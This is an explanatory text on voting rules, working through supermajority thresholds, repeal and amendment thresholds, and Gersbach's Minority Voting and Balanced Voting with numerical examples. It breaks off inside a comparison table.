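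How much a supermajority rule preserves the status quo depends on how large majorities usually are. DeCock (2026), in *Did any SD ballot issue pass by 60% in past 5 years?*, checked South Dakota's record before a vote on raising the threshold for constitutional amendments to 60%. Four of 13 measures had passed since 2020, and none of those passed in the previous five years had got more than 60%. A 60% rule applied to every measure in those five years would have left the status quo in place each time. The vote shares don't show whether the four measures that passed were mistakes or improvements.

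Some political scientists see the instability of majority rule as a protection for minorities. Today's losers can break up the winning coalition, as the 49 farmers could, so no group has to lose forever. Under a high threshold, a minority harmed by an existing law needs far more allies to change it.

A threshold that varies with the proposal can avoid some of this trade-off. In *Dividing resources by flexible majority rules*, Gersbach (2004) considers a required majority that rises with the largest difference between two people's shares. Suppose an equal split of the 60 francs needs two votes and any unequal division needs three. Ben and Cleo can then replace Ann's 60 with an equal split, which nobody can overturn because any other division of the full 60 leaves someone with less than 20, who would vote against it. If Ann and Ben already have 30 each, however, only Cleo would vote for an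 equal split, so it fails.

In Gersbach's model, voters can wait for a later agreement. If they value future money almost as much as present money, the rule leads to an even division with nothing wasted. Impatient voters need additional rules, such as a right for the opposition to make proposals.

### Splitting a large change into small ones

If larger changes need larger majorities, supporters can get around the rule by splitting a proposal into smaller ones. Suppose a tax change of x percentage points needs 50 + 5x per cent of the vote, and 60% of voters want to raise the tax by 4 points. The proposal needs 70% and fails, but four separate rises of 1 point need only 55% each, and all of them pass. Forty rises of a tenth of a point would need only 50.5% each, so a bare majority could raise the tax as far as it likes by taking small enough steps.

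The procedure for building a cycle path one kilometre at a time avoids this weakness, even though every step is small, because its thresholds, like those of Gersbach and Tejada, depend on the total level a vote would reach. The fourth kilometre needs 87.5% regardless of how the town got to the third.

Cumulative counting applies the same principle to the tax. It measures each rise from a fixed baseline, so the four steps need majorities of 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%. The 60% majority can raise the tax by only 2 points. The version of Voting Twice that ties the threshold to a country's total debt also works this way, because borrowing in instalments does not remove earlier debt from the total.

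Someone has to choose the baseline and decide how long it lasts. If the baseline never changes, a tax rate from decades ago keeps constraining people whose circumstances are quite different. If it resets every four years, a 55% majority can raise the rate by a point each time, for a total of 4 points after twelve years.

The definition of x matters as much. A package that raises one group's taxes by 4 points and cuts another's by the same amount may leave the total unchanged, so it would need only half the votes if x measured the change in the total. Defining x as the largest change for any one citizen prevents this, but also raises the threshold for a reform that hurts very few people.

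A waiting period is cruder but easier to enforce. If parliament may change a given tax only once every two years, four steps take six years, and the majority will probably have to win an election in that time. The delay also applies to corrections, so the rule needs an exception for emergencies, which governments will be tempted to use. Waiting periods work best alongside cumulative counting, because alone they only slow a patient majority.

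### Which majority may repeal a decision

Thresholds below one half create a cycle even with two options. If 26 people out of 100 can pass a law, the other 74 can repeal it, and the 26 can pass it again. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, describe this problem and explain that it does not arise when a decision is hard to reverse, such as declaring war or giving a professor tenure, or when whoever controls the agenda never puts the repeal to a vote.

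If nobody changes their mind, a law can be repeatedly passed and repealed only when the thresholds for passing and repealing it add up to less than 100%. A law that passes with 25% therefore needs a repeal threshold of at least 75% to prevent this cycle.

The formula for flexible thresholds gives exactly this pairing. Repeal turns the supporters' gain g into a loss and the opponents' loss l into a gain, so the opponents' share must exceed g/(g + l), which is 100% minus the original threshold. For a law that gives each supporter 10 and costs each opponent 30, the thresholds are 75% to pass it and 25% to repeal it. Constitutions could choose otherwise:

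| Votes needed to repeal a law that needed 75% | The law survives until its support falls below |
|---|---|
| 75% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 75% |

Under the first option, a law can survive with 30% support, even if its 30 supporters gain 300 in total and its 70 opponents lose 2,100. Under the last, 26 people can strike down a law that 74 want. Repeal is better for the group in total, since the 74 gain 740 from the law and the 26 lose 780, but it looks like tyranny of the minority. An expiry date has much the same effect and is less provocative. The law lapses after, say, ten years unless 75% vote to renew it.

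The pairing also assumes that repeal restores what was there before. Once a town has built a bridge, closing it does not bring back the money, so g and l differ, and the threshold should too.

### Which majority may change the rule

Barberà and Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if no other rule has enough supporters to replace it in a vote held under the current rule. In their model, members choose a voting threshold before they know what proposals will come up. Each member knows only how likely they are to favour a change, and gains 1 if their side wins and 0 otherwise.

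In a group whose members are all equally likely to favour change, simple majority rule is self-stable, and with an odd number of members it is the only self-stable rule. This holds even if every member is unlikely to favour change. Whatever the split, each member is more likely to be on the larger side, so each wants the larger side to win.

This no longer holds when members differ in how often they favour change. Suppose a group of ten has six reformers, who each favour change 99% of the time, and four sceptics, who each favour it 1% of the time. When exactly four people favour a change, they are almost certainly all reformers, so a given reformer has nearly a two-thirds chance of being one of them. When only three favour it, the chance is just under half. Reformers therefore want a threshold of four votes, and by similar reasoning the sceptics want eight.

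Simple majority rule requires six votes, so the six reformers can lower the threshold to four. The four sceptics can then raise it to eight, where it stays because the reformers do not have eight votes. Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable.

Sometimes no voting rule is stable, because under any rule enough voters would vote to replace it. Barberà and Jackson give the example of five voters, three of whom favour change with probability 1/2, one with 3/8 and one with 3/16. The first three want a threshold of two votes, the fourth wants three and the fifth wants four. When the threshold is three, the first three voters can lower it to two. When it is two, the fourth and fifth can raise it back to three.

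This helps explain why constitutions set a separate threshold for their own amendment. Simple majority rule for ordinary decisions, combined with unanimity for changing that rule, is self-stable in every society. Majority rule gives the highest total of expected results in this model, so any other threshold leaves somebody worse off, who then blocks the change.

The more familiar combination of a one-half threshold for ordinary decisions and a two-thirds threshold for amendments can be unstable. With 11 reformers and 5 sceptics, the reformers hold 69% of the votes, enough to lower the threshold for ordinary decisions below one half. The combination is stable if at least a third of the members do not want a lower threshold for ordinary decisions and at least a third do not want a higher one.

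Barberà and Jackson try to predict which rules last, without claiming that those rules are good. Requiring unanimity for amendments would protect a bad rule as firmly as a good one. Their main model also gives every voter the same stake, an assumption that flexible thresholds are meant to avoid. They note that some results still hold if people who are more likely to want change also care more about getting it.

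An ordinary law cannot protect flexible rules. *The Rebirth of Constitutional Constraints* (1999), an essay on a proposed supermajority rule for spending by the US Congress, argues that a simple majority could repeal such a rule or vote itself an exception unless the constitution contained it. If the rule were an ordinary law, a government with 52% of the seats that needed 60% to approve its deficit could first repeal the 60% requirement.

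Putting a supermajority rule in the constitution does not protect it if a simple majority can amend the constitution. California used to require two thirds of the vote to pass local school bonds, but a statewide initiative could change that requirement with a simple majority. Barberà and Jackson call this arrangement inherently unstable, and in 2000 voters cut the requirement to 55% with 53.4% of the vote.

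California later considered a partial remedy, ACA 13. According to Ballotpedia's *California Vote Requirements for Initiatives Requiring Supermajority Votes Amendment (2026)*, an initiative proposing a higher threshold for future votes would itself have had to reach that threshold. This would have prevented a bare majority from imposing a two-thirds rule on later voters, but it would not have stopped the 2000 vote, which lowered a threshold.

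Under the same test, six reformers in the ten-person group can still lower the threshold from six votes to four, but raising it to eight now takes eight votes, so the four sceptics can no longer reverse the change. A rule that restricts only increases therefore makes low thresholds hard to reverse. Lowering a threshold would also have to require a majority at least as large as the old one.

Californians never voted on ACA 13. According to the state's association of special districts (CSDA, 2026), a deal in June 2026 replaced it with a narrower question, Proposition 43, which would have raised the threshold for local special taxes proposed by citizens from a simple majority to two thirds. Voters rejected Proposition 43 in November (Yu, 2026).

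South Dakotans voted down a proposed 60% threshold for constitutional amendments (Wetsch, *Citizenship voting, unclaimed property issues pass*, 2026). On the same day, North Dakotans rejected a similar measure by about 56% to 44% (KFGO, *Voters reject higher bar to amend North Dakota's constitution*, 2026). In either state, a bare majority could have bound later majorities to a higher threshold.

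## Two-stage voting in which the losers set the taxes by unanimity

A flexible threshold can stop a proposal that does more harm than good, but it doesn't protect the people who lose when a good proposal passes. Minority Voting is meant to protect them by adding a second stage. Everyone votes on whether to build a public project, and if it passes, only those who voted against it decide who pays. Gersbach set out the rule in the 2007 paper that supplied the model for the five citizens, and published it as a journal article in 2009.

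The name "minority voting" can mislead. It refers to who may vote in the second round. A referee for the journal pointed out, in *Report on "Minority Voting and Public Project Provision" by H. Gersbach*, that the name does not refer to how many votes a proposal needs.

In the 2017 version of the paper, a chapter of his book *Redesigning Democracy*, Gersbach explains why both votes concern the same project. People who care a great deal about the vote they lost gain little from a special say over something that hardly matters to them. Fahrenberger and Gersbach (2008), in *Minority Voting and Long-Term Decisions*, apply the idea of giving losers a special say to separate decisions.

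### The five steps

The tax cap still applies, and citizens again know each other's values. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Citizens apply to set the agenda, and a fair lottery picks one of them. If nobody applies, the status quo stays.
2. The agenda setter proposes either the project or a pure redistribution of money, without saying who will pay.
3. Everyone votes. Without a simple majority in favour, the status quo stays.
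4. Those who voted no can apply to write the financing plan, and a lottery picks one of them. The plan states a tax or a subsidy for every citizen, including those who voted yes.
5. Those who voted no vote on the plan. If they all accept it, the project goes ahead with those taxes. A single refusal restores the status quo, with no project and no taxes.

Anyone who votes yes in step 3 therefore gives up any say over their own tax bill, while anyone who votes no keeps a veto. If everybody votes yes, the project cannot go ahead, because nobody is left to write the financing plan.

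### Reasoning backwards through the example

Citizens A to E value the project at 9, 8, 6, 1 and −1. It costs 10, λ is 0.2 and the cap is 5. Their choices are easiest to work out backwards from the last step.

Suppose A, B and C have voted yes, so D and E vote on the financing plan. D accepts any plan that taxes D at most 1, and E accepts any plan that pays E at least 1. As before, people who neither gain nor lose vote yes.

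Whether D or E writes the plan, that person will tax A, B and C at the cap because they no longer have a vote, for a total of 15. If E writes it, E also takes 1 from D. The total of 16 yields 16 / 1.2 = 13.33 in revenue, the project costs 10, and E keeps 3.33. If D writes it, the 15 yields 12.5 in revenue. D has to pay E 1 in compensation and keeps the 1.5 left after the project is paid for.

| Citizen | Value of the project | Result if D writes the plan | Result if E writes the plan |
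|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| E | −1 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Total | 23 | 10.5 | 10.33 |

Nobody ends up worse off than under the status quo. The totals fall short of 11, the best possible total, only by λ times the subsidies that D and E receive.

In step 3, all citizens can foresee that a yes vote will cost them 5 if the project goes ahead, so those who value the project at less than 5 never vote yes. A, B and C value it at more, but they too would rather vote no and have a chance of writing the plan. They vote yes because all three votes are necessary. If C votes no, the project fails and C gets 0 instead of 1. The same reasoning holds in general, so only citizens who value the project at no less than the cap vote yes, and the majority is always the smallest possible.

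In steps 1 and 2, all five citizens apply because each expects to gain, and the lottery winner proposes the project. D and E would have proposed a pure transfer under simple majority rule, but they cannot profit from one here. A pure transfer would never win a majority, because its supporters would get only a tax bill that they had no vote on.

If D and E are equally likely to write the plan, the expected total is 10.42, about twice the 5.13 under simple majority rule. The person who writes the taxes still makes a private profit, but D and E keep only 1.5 and 3.33, compared with the 6.67 A kept as setter under simple majority rule. Taxes also match benefits only roughly, since A and C both pay 5 although A gets 50% more from the project.

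### When more citizens could vote yes than the majority needs

In the example, exactly three citizens value the project at 5 or more, so none of them can leave the yes vote to somebody else. Suppose instead that A, B, C and D each value it at 6 and E still values it at −1. The values again add up to 23, but now one of the four can vote no and the project still passes.

Each of the four would like to be the only one of them to vote no. A yes voter pays 5 and gains 1. If three vote yes and the fourth votes no, the fourth joins E in the second round. Half the time E writes the plan and charges the fourth citizen 5, who then gains 1. The other half, the fourth citizen writes it, keeps 1.5 after compensating E, and gains 7.5, so the average gain is 4.25. But if two of the four vote no, the project fails and everybody gets 0.

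Gersbach assumes that the citizens who value the project most vote yes and the rest vote no, which he calls "Maximal Magnanimity". He presents this as a plausible way to choose among many equilibria, but the rule itself does not guarantee it. If the four cannot coordinate, each may vote yes only some of the time. A yes vote yields 1 if at least two of the other three vote yes, while a no vote yields 4.25 on average, but only if all three do. The expected payoffs are equal when everyone votes yes with a probability of 48%. The project then gets the three votes it needs only 28% of the time, although everyone knows it is worth nearly twice its cost.

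### Why the tax cap matters so much

Under Minority Voting, the cap limits both the risk that people take when they vote yes and the revenue available to pay for the project and compensate the losers. A cap that is too high discourages people from voting yes, and one that is too low leaves the project without enough money.

If the cap rises to 7, only A and B value the project at the cap or more. C would gain 6 and pay 7, so C votes no. Everyone foresees this, so nobody proposes the project, and the group forgoes a project worth 23 that would cost 12 in taxes. If the cap falls to 4, A, B and C would pay 12 between them, which yields exactly the project's cost of 10. Nothing is left to compensate E, and D would add at most 1, which yields 0.83.

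| Tax cap | Result under Minority Voting | Expected total, Minority Voting | Expected total, simple majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Too little revenue, so nobody proposes the project | 0 | 5.67 |
| 5 | A, B and C vote yes | 10.42 | 5.13 |
| 6 | A, B and C vote yes, though C gains nothing | 9.92 | 6.8 |
| 7 | Too few yes votes, so nobody proposes the project | 0 | 8.4 |

Any cap between about 4.07 and 6 works for this project. Simple majority rule is much less sensitive to the cap, and at a cap of 7 it does best of all. Building the project lets a setter tax four people rather than two, and with such a high cap the extra revenue is worth more than the project costs, so even D and E propose it.

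A project that everyone considers worthwhile can still fail under the two-stage rule if nobody values it as highly as the tax cap. Suppose all five citizens value it at 4 and the cap is 5. Equal taxes of 2.4 each would leave everyone 1.6 better off, but a yes vote risks paying 5 for something worth 4, so nobody proposes the project. Under simple majority rule, the setter would charge two citizens 4 and two others 5, and the group would gain 7 of the available 8. If all five valued the project at 3, it would not be built under either rule, but simple majority rule would also produce a pure transfer that loses the group 1.67. At values of 5 or more, the two rules give the same total.

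Gersbach suggests choosing the cap to maximize welfare, or holding a separate vote on it beforehand. That vote would work well in the example because A, B and C pay the cap, so they would choose the lowest one that still covers the costs, about 4.07. D and E would then keep almost nothing, and the total would rise to 10.8. The method requires people to know that 4.07 is the lowest cap that works.

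Tax caps that exist for other reasons are unlikely to suit Minority Voting. Gersbach mentions a 1983 ruling in which the German Constitutional Court declared tax burdens unconstitutional if they fundamentally impaired a person's wealth. Such a ceiling limits a person's total taxes and is far higher than what a road or a park is worth to almost anybody. Hardly anyone could safely vote yes under it, so Minority Voting needs a much lower cap for each project or type of project.

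### The comparison with simple majority rule

Minority Voting with unanimity removes three of the four kinds of waste that Gersbach lists. It never adopts a bad project, because a project worth less than its cost in taxes must leave somebody worse off than under the status quo, which the rule prevents. It never adopts pure redistribution, because no majority supports it. It never rejects a good project that someone has proposed, because people propose a project only when they foresee that it will pass both votes.

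The remaining waste is that some good projects never reach a vote, either because too few citizens value the project at the cap or more, or because the capped taxes cannot cover both the cost and the compensation.

Gersbach states exactly when this makes simple majority rule better. Take a given set of values and a given agenda setter under simple majority rule. The total is higher under simple majority rule if it builds the project, Minority Voting does not, and

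sum of the values > (1 + λ) × cost + λ × subsidies paid under simple majority rule.

In every other case, Minority Voting does at least as well. With a cap of 7 and A as the setter, the values add up to 23, which exceeds the right-hand side of 12 + 0.2 × 12.5 = 14.5, so simple majority rule does better.

When the setter is not yet known, simple majority rule should be judged by its average result over all possible setters. It is better than Minority Voting if Minority Voting would not build the project and this average is above the status quo. With a cap of 4, there is a 40% chance that D or E becomes the setter and simply takes money from two others, but the average result is still 5.67, well above 0.

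These results do not show how often each case occurs. Gersbach calls them a first pass and does not average over the values that citizens might have. A rough calculation suggests that the unfavourable case could be common. Suppose five citizens' values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between −2 and 10, with the same cost and a cap of 5. The project is then worth its cost about 84% of the time, but three or more citizens value it at 5 or above only about 35% of the time. In a large population with the same spread of values, only about 42% of people would value the project at 5 or more, so a majority would almost never do so.

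Gersbach also concedes that another rule does at least as well in his model. Anyone may write a complete proposal, including taxes, and it passes only if everyone accepts it. With the five citizens and a cap of 5, this rule gives an expected total of 10.65, compared with 10.42 under Minority Voting, and it still works with a cap of 7. He requires that the constitution be able to forbid pure redistribution, although under unanimity the people who would pay for a transfer could vote no.

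The case for Minority Voting over full unanimity has to rest on bargaining and hidden preferences, which the model leaves out. If all five citizens have a veto, each can hold out for a larger share. Minority Voting gives only two of them a veto, so fewer people can hold out. The other three have already accepted the highest tax they could face.

A later procedure does more to limit what agenda setters gain from writing the proposal. In *Channeling the Say in Political Decision Bodies*, Gersbach, Imhof and Tejada combine two rounds of proposals, a right for the minority to move first and a ban on subsidies for agenda setters. They show that a large group with varied interests then reaches the best possible outcome.

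### The referee's objections and the 2017 version

The journal's referee praised Minority Voting as a novel and creative mechanism but questioned several assumptions. The 2017 version of the paper contains answers to most of these points, some more convincing than others.

The most serious objection is to the assumption that voters know exactly how much the project is worth to everyone else, which the referee called clearly unrealistic. Gersbach accepts that without this knowledge the citizens who gain most would find it harder to coordinate, and fewer projects would pass the first vote. The 28% figure above gives an idea of how bad this could be, although everyone knows the values in that example.

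Gersbach offers a possible remedy, the "Initiative Group Scheme", in which citizens can pay a fee to join a group in favour of the project. If the group reaches a set size, the whole electorate votes on the financing. A fee well below the tax cap would make showing support less risky, and officials could adjust the fee and the required size. He only conjectures that the scheme would work in larger electorates.

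His answer leaves out that private values cause trouble in the second vote too. Suppose D is writing the plan and knows only that E's loss is equally likely to be 1 or 2.4. After paying for the project, D has 2.5 left. Offering E 2.4 always succeeds and leaves D with 1.1, counting D's own benefit of 1. Offering E only 1 succeeds half the time and then gives D 2.5, for an average of 1.25. D therefore makes the low offer, and half the time E refuses and the project fails, even though it would have gained the group 9.6 before the waste from subsidies. E also has a reason to exaggerate the loss, and E's veto gives others a reason to offer bribes.

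A default tax plan, or further rounds of proposals, could prevent such a failure. In 2007 Gersbach thought that these additions would not tend to make the rule more efficient, but in 2017 he left the question to future research. With a default plan, the losers could no longer protect themselves by refusing, so their protection would depend on the terms of the default.

The referee also suggested a more realistic model in which people like the project equally but have different incomes, and asked whether taxes would then rise with income. Gersbach answers that the cap would have to rise with income. Under unanimity, a rich citizen with a high cap might then gain nothing from the project and refuse to support it. He proposes requiring only a simple majority in the second vote, so that rich citizens cannot block the financing. But the first vote still needs a majority of people who value the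 project at more than their own cap, and rich citizens would be hard to win over there as well.

Another objection concerns redistribution, which counts as pure waste in a model whose citizens do not mind risk. As the referee noted, real welfare states insure people against misfortunes that private insurance does not cover, and a rule that makes redistribution impossible would look much worse to anyone who fears poverty. Gersbach proposes using Minority Voting only for projects and deciding on a general redistribution scheme separately, by ordinary majority rule. This allows social insurance, but it also allows the transfers that Minority Voting was meant to prevent, unless something else limits the separate vote. A scheme that sets the same benefits for everyone with the same income would give a majority fewer ways to single out its victims than one that names the people who pay.

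The referee thought the tax cap seemed somewhat arbitrary for people who also receive a subsidy, because it applies to the tax before the subsidy is subtracted. A plan that taxed someone 8 and paid them back 6 would break a cap of 5, although the person would lose only 2. Gersbach replies that nobody in his equilibria pays a tax and receives a subsidy at the same time, so the distinction makes no difference there. This is a good answer, since paying people back their own money would waste λ and leave the setter with less.

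The referee's last major point was that the paper said little about which real projects the rule would suit, and that voters might be hard to persuade because Minority Voting is not always better than simple majority rule. Gersbach's 2017 chapter discusses several variations meant to make the rule more practical but does not name a project or a body that could use it. Other researchers have done little to fill the gap. RePEc, an index of economics papers, lists only three works that cite Gersbach's article, and he is an author of two of them.

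### A simple majority in the second vote

Gersbach proposed two versions of the second vote but worked out only the one with unanimity. With five citizens the choice hardly matters, because a majority of two people is both of them, but it matters once three or more people vote no.

Suppose seven citizens vote on a project that costs 10, with λ at 0.2 and taxes capped at 5 per citizen. Four value it at 6 each and vote yes, while the other three lose 3 each. The project's total value is 24 − 9 = 15, which is 3 more than the 12 in taxes needed to fund it. Under unanimity, the four yes voters can pay at most 20 in taxes, which raises 16.67. Funding the project and compensating the losers would take 19, so the project fails.

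With a simple majority, the citizen who writes the plan needs only one other vote. The plan pays 3 to one loser and taxes the other loser 5, which brings total taxes to 25 and revenue to 20.83. The project goes ahead, and the writer gains 4.83. The outvoted loser loses 8 in total from the project's harm and the tax. The whole group gains 0.83 of the 3 available.

If the three opponents lose 5 each instead of 3, the project is worth 3 less than it costs. Unanimity still blocks it, but a simple majority still lets it through because the writer can compensate one loser, tax the other and end up 0.83 better off. The outvoted loser is now 10 worse off, and the group as a whole loses 5.17.

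An easier second vote thus allows more good projects and some bad ones, as Gersbach expects. Pure redistribution still fails because a yes vote in the first round would bring only a tax bill. The yes voters are as safe as before because they never vote for a project worth less to them than the cap. People who lose both votes bear all the risk. Gersbach argues that these "double losers" might take some comfort from having had more voting rights than the first majority, but an extra vote does little to make up for a loss of 10.

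*Ex Interim Voting*, by Nicklisch and Fischer, compares the two requirements in a simpler setting, a laboratory experiment. Participants chose how much to contribute to a public good, saw everybody's contribution, and then voted on whether to provide the good. If the vote failed, they got their money back minus a fee. Contributions were highest when the vote had to be unanimous, but results for overall efficiency were mixed. Unlike the losers in Minority Voting, these participants could not tax anyone else, so the experiment tests how a veto affects voluntary payments, not how people would use it against a majority that can no longer vote.

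## Giving up a vote now for a vote later: Minority Voting and Balanced Voting

Under Minority Voting on a single project, the losers of the first vote decide who pays for it. The same idea can link two separate decisions. Suppose a city votes on an expressway and later on an airport. Everyone votes on the expressway, but only the people who lose that vote may vote on the airport. If the expressway is approved, residents who opposed it and now live with its noise have a better chance of stopping the airport. If it is rejected, its supporters have a better chance of getting at least the airport.

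The drawback is that more than half the city has no vote on the airport, although the airport affects them too. In a 2010 journal article, Fahrenberger and Gersbach work out when the protection outweighs this drawback.

### When a second loss hurts more than the first

In the model, a committee with an odd number of members votes on two projects, one in each of two periods. The first is worth −1, −γ, γ or 1 to each member, with equal probability, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Members vote openly and know each other's values. Each member's value for the second project can be anything from −1 to 1, regardless of how the first affected them. If the first project goes ahead, some or all of its effect lasts into the second period. The members are risk-averse, so a loss hurts more when it comes on top of an earlier one.

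As with a single project, any member whose vote the winning side doesn't need will vote with the losing side to keep a vote in the second round, so the majority is always as small as possible. The first project still passes in exactly the same cases as under simple majority rule, so the two rules differ only in who votes on the second project.

A person's chance of getting their way falls as more people vote. If every voter is equally likely to want either result, the chance with n voters is

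1/2 + C(n − 1, k) / 2^n,

where k is (n − 1)/2, rounded down, and C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n − 1. This gives 100% for somebody who decides alone, 75% with two or three voters, and 69% with four or five.

In a committee of five, simple majority rule therefore gives everyone a 69% chance of getting their way in the second vote. Minority Voting raises this to 75% for the two who lost the first vote and cuts it to 50% for the three who won, because they have to accept whatever the other two decide. Three people's chances fall by 19 percentage points each, while two people's rise by 6 each. This raises utilitarian welfare only if getting their way in the second vote matters at least 4.5 times as much to the first-vote losers as to the winners. In a very large committee the factor is about 2.4.

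Risk aversion can make the losers care that much more. Fahrenberger and Gersbach use the utility function −e^(−rx), where x is what a person has gained or lost so far and r measures risk aversion. If the effect of the first project lasts in full, a member who lost 1 from it cares e^(2r) times as much about the second vote as a member who gained 1. The factor reaches 4.5 when r is 0.75. At that level, a person would give up about 0.34 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses them 1. If only half the effect lasts, r has to be 1.5 to reach the same factor. If the first project fails, nobody carries a loss forward, and simple majority rule is always better.

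A committee has to choose its rule before it knows any of this. Fahrenberger and Gersbach prove that Minority Voting still gives the higher expected total if r is large enough. For three members and γ = 0.5, the threshold is about 1.2 if 90% of the first project's effect lasts, and about 10.9 if only 10% does. In the first case, members would have to be willing to give up half a unit to avoid the coin toss, which is cautious but not absurd. In the second, they would have to be willing to give up 0.94, nearly the whole amount at stake. Minority Voting therefore suits long-lasting projects such as roads and airports better than decisions whose effects soon wear off.

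The rule also requires more risk aversion in larger committees, because the first project may hurt only one member while the rest of the voting minority are supporters who voted no to keep a vote on the second project. Fahrenberger and Gersbach therefore recommend it only for small and medium-sized committees.

These results assume that the two projects affect people independently, so anyone who loses twice does so by bad luck. Minority Voting does more good when the same people lose each time. Suppose each project gives 1 to the same three members and takes 1 from the same two, and everyone votes honestly. Under simple majority rule both projects pass, and each of the two losers ends up 2 worse off. Under Minority Voting they lose the first vote but block the second project. The total gain falls from 2 to 1, but if the first project's effect lasts, Minority Voting is better once r exceeds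 about 0.14.

### When people mind seeing others lose

Minority Voting can also help when nobody is risk-averse, if people dislike seeing others lose repeatedly. Fahrenberger and Gersbach (2012), in *Preferences for harmony and minority voting*, call this a preference for harmony. In their model, each member adds up their own benefits from the two projects and subtracts 2y/w for every other member who loses both votes, but nothing for a member who loses only one. Here w is the size of the committee and y is the strength of the preference. Biard, Diss and Larabi (2026) restate and extend the model in *A weighted mechanism for minority voting in sequential voting*.

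Fahrenberger and Gersbach find that Minority Voting is better than simple majority rule if this preference is strong enough. Suppose four members of a committee of five want the first project and one does not. Under simple majority rule, the loser has a 31% chance of losing again. Under Minority Voting, if all four supporters vote yes, the loser decides the second project alone and cannot lose twice. Taking the vote away from the other four reduces the group's expected benefits by 0.22, while avoiding the double defeat is worth 0.5y, so Minority Voting is better if y is above 0.44.

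But each of the four supporters is tempted to vote no in the first round, because that would raise their own chance of winning in the second from 50% to 75%. It would also raise the real loser's chance of losing again from zero to 25%. A supporter who does this gains 0.125 on average and loses 0.1y from the risk of disharmony, so somebody will vote no unless y is at least 1.25. Below that level, simple majority rule remains better.

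At y = 1.25, each member minds a colleague losing twice as much as being outvoted themselves on a project of average importance. Members of a small committee might care that much about each other. In the model, concern for any one person shrinks as the group grows, which seems realistic.

### Letting the winners keep part of a vote

Biard and colleagues argue that Minority Voting may replace a tyranny of the majority with one of the minority, because the winners of the first round lose their vote in the second. In their version, the losers have a full vote in the second round and the winners' votes have a weight α between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 gives Minority Voting and a weight of 1 gives simple majority rule.

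In their example, five voters value the first project at 0.7, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.6, and α is 0.6. If everyone votes honestly, the project passes by four votes to one. In the second round the four winners have 0.6 votes each and the loser has 1, for a total of 3.4, so a proposal needs more than 1.7 to pass. If the first voter votes no instead, the project still passes by three to two, and this voter enters the second round with a full vote.

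The strategic voter gains only a little from this trick. After honest voting, any three of the five voters can outvote the other two, just as under simple majority rule, so the loser's extra weight makes no difference and everyone has a 69% chance of getting their way. After the strategic vote, the two full votes together outweigh the three partial ones by 2 to 1.8. The chance rises to 75% for the strategic voter and the real loser, and falls to 62.5% for the other three. Even a voter who worries about repeated losers has no reason to vote honestly here.

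If people care only about their own benefits, the expected total is highest across a range of weights up to and including 1. Biard and colleagues calculate that this range starts at 0.505 for three voters, 0.677 for five and 0.758 for seven. They see a weight slightly below 1 as a compromise that softens both kinds of tyranny without lowering welfare.

In small committees, though, such a weight never changes the result. With five voters, three partial votes outweigh two full ones whenever α is above two thirds, so the second round always has the same result as simple majority rule. For 21 voters, the range starts at 0.859, and that weight changes the result about once in 10,000 votes. Equal weights do best in this setting because losing the first vote doesn't indicate that someone cares more about the second.

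Preferences for harmony are a better reason to choose a weight in between. In one example, five members of a committee of 101 dislike the first project, and as many supporters as possible vote no to keep a full vote. Minority Voting does better than simple majority rule when y exceeds about 3.75, but at that point a weight of about 0.4 does better than either. A weight of 0.1 does better than Minority Voting until y reaches about 46. With a weight of 0.1, each winner has about a tenth of a loser's influence, while the losers' own influence falls by only about half a percent.

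A higher weight makes it more likely that the losers lose again, so a stronger preference for harmony must favour a lower weight. Biard and colleagues interpret these critical values the other way round, as the points above which the higher weights win. But their formula divides by the change in the losers' chances, which is negative in these comparisons, so the inequality reverses.

### Balanced Voting: abstain now, vote later

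Under Minority Voting, people who hardly care about the first decision can get a vote on the second only by losing. Balanced Voting also lets them get one by abstaining. *Balanced Voting* (Gersbach and Wickramage, 2015) proposes the rule for fundamental decisions, such as whether to give up nuclear power. The first vote settles the direction and the second how to carry it out. Only those who lost or abstained in the first round vote in the second, unless everybody abstained or everybody voted the same way, in which case all may vote again.

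Gersbach illustrates the rule with five friends planning a weekend. They first choose between France and Italy and then between a bicycle tour and a hike. A, B and C vote on the country, and A and B win. D and E abstain because they care more about the type of tour. In the second round C, D and E vote, and C and D outvote E. Everyone except E wins one of the two votes.

To find out who would abstain, Gersbach and Wickramage assume that everyone gains 1 from their preferred variant (the type of tour). Strongly inclined people gain a further H, well above 1, from their preferred direction (the country), while weakly inclined people gain only a small amount h. Nobody knows the others' preferences, and everyone is equally likely to lean either way on each question.

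Suppose one of the friends expects two of the others to vote on the country and two to abstain. Voting too raises the chance of getting the preferred country from 50% to 75%, but lowers the chance of getting the preferred tour from 72% to 56%. A voter who wins the first round, which happens 75% of the time, has no say in the second and gets the preferred tour half the time. A voter who loses decides together with the two abstainers and gets it 75% of the time. Voting on the country is worthwhile if 0.25 times the value of the preferred country exceeds 0.156 times the value of the preferred tour, so the country must be worth more than 0.625 times as much as the tour.

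The dividing line depends on how many others vote. Among five friends it lies between 0.56 and 0.94, so anyone with H above 1 votes on the country and anyone with h below 0.56 abstains, whatever they expect the others to do. The lower limit, which applies in the extreme case where nobody else votes in the first round, drops to about 0.09 for 101 people and 0.03 for 1,001. Those limits look very restrictive for a national vote, but if half of a large electorate votes on the direction, people abstain whenever it is worth less than about 0.4 times as much as the variant.

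### The comparison with storable votes

Storable votes also let people put more weight on what matters to them, by giving each voter a stock of votes to spread over several issues. *Agenda control as a cheap talk game* (Casella, 2011) studies a version in which everyone has an ordinary vote on each issue and one bonus vote to use on any of them. If the others use their bonus votes on the issues they care about most, each voter should do the same. Nobody can predict where the other bonus votes will go, so voters need only consider how much each issue matters to them.

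Casella shows that with an even number of voters, some value of the bonus vote always beats simple majority rule. With an odd number n of voters and two issues, some value does if a voter's expected stake in the issue they care about more is greater than 1 + 1/n times the average stake. If stakes are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the ratio is 4/3, so the condition holds with five or more voters.

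Gersbach and Wickramage compare Balanced Voting with a reduced version in which people have a single vote to use on either decision. They do not compare it with Casella's rule, under which everyone keeps an ordinary vote on both. The table shows how the rules work for the five friends if A, B and C are strongly inclined (H = 4) and D and E weakly inclined (h = 0.1).

| Rule | A, B and C: right country | A, B and C: right tour | D and E: right country | D and E: right tour | Expected total |
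|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority rule twice | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% | 11.8 |
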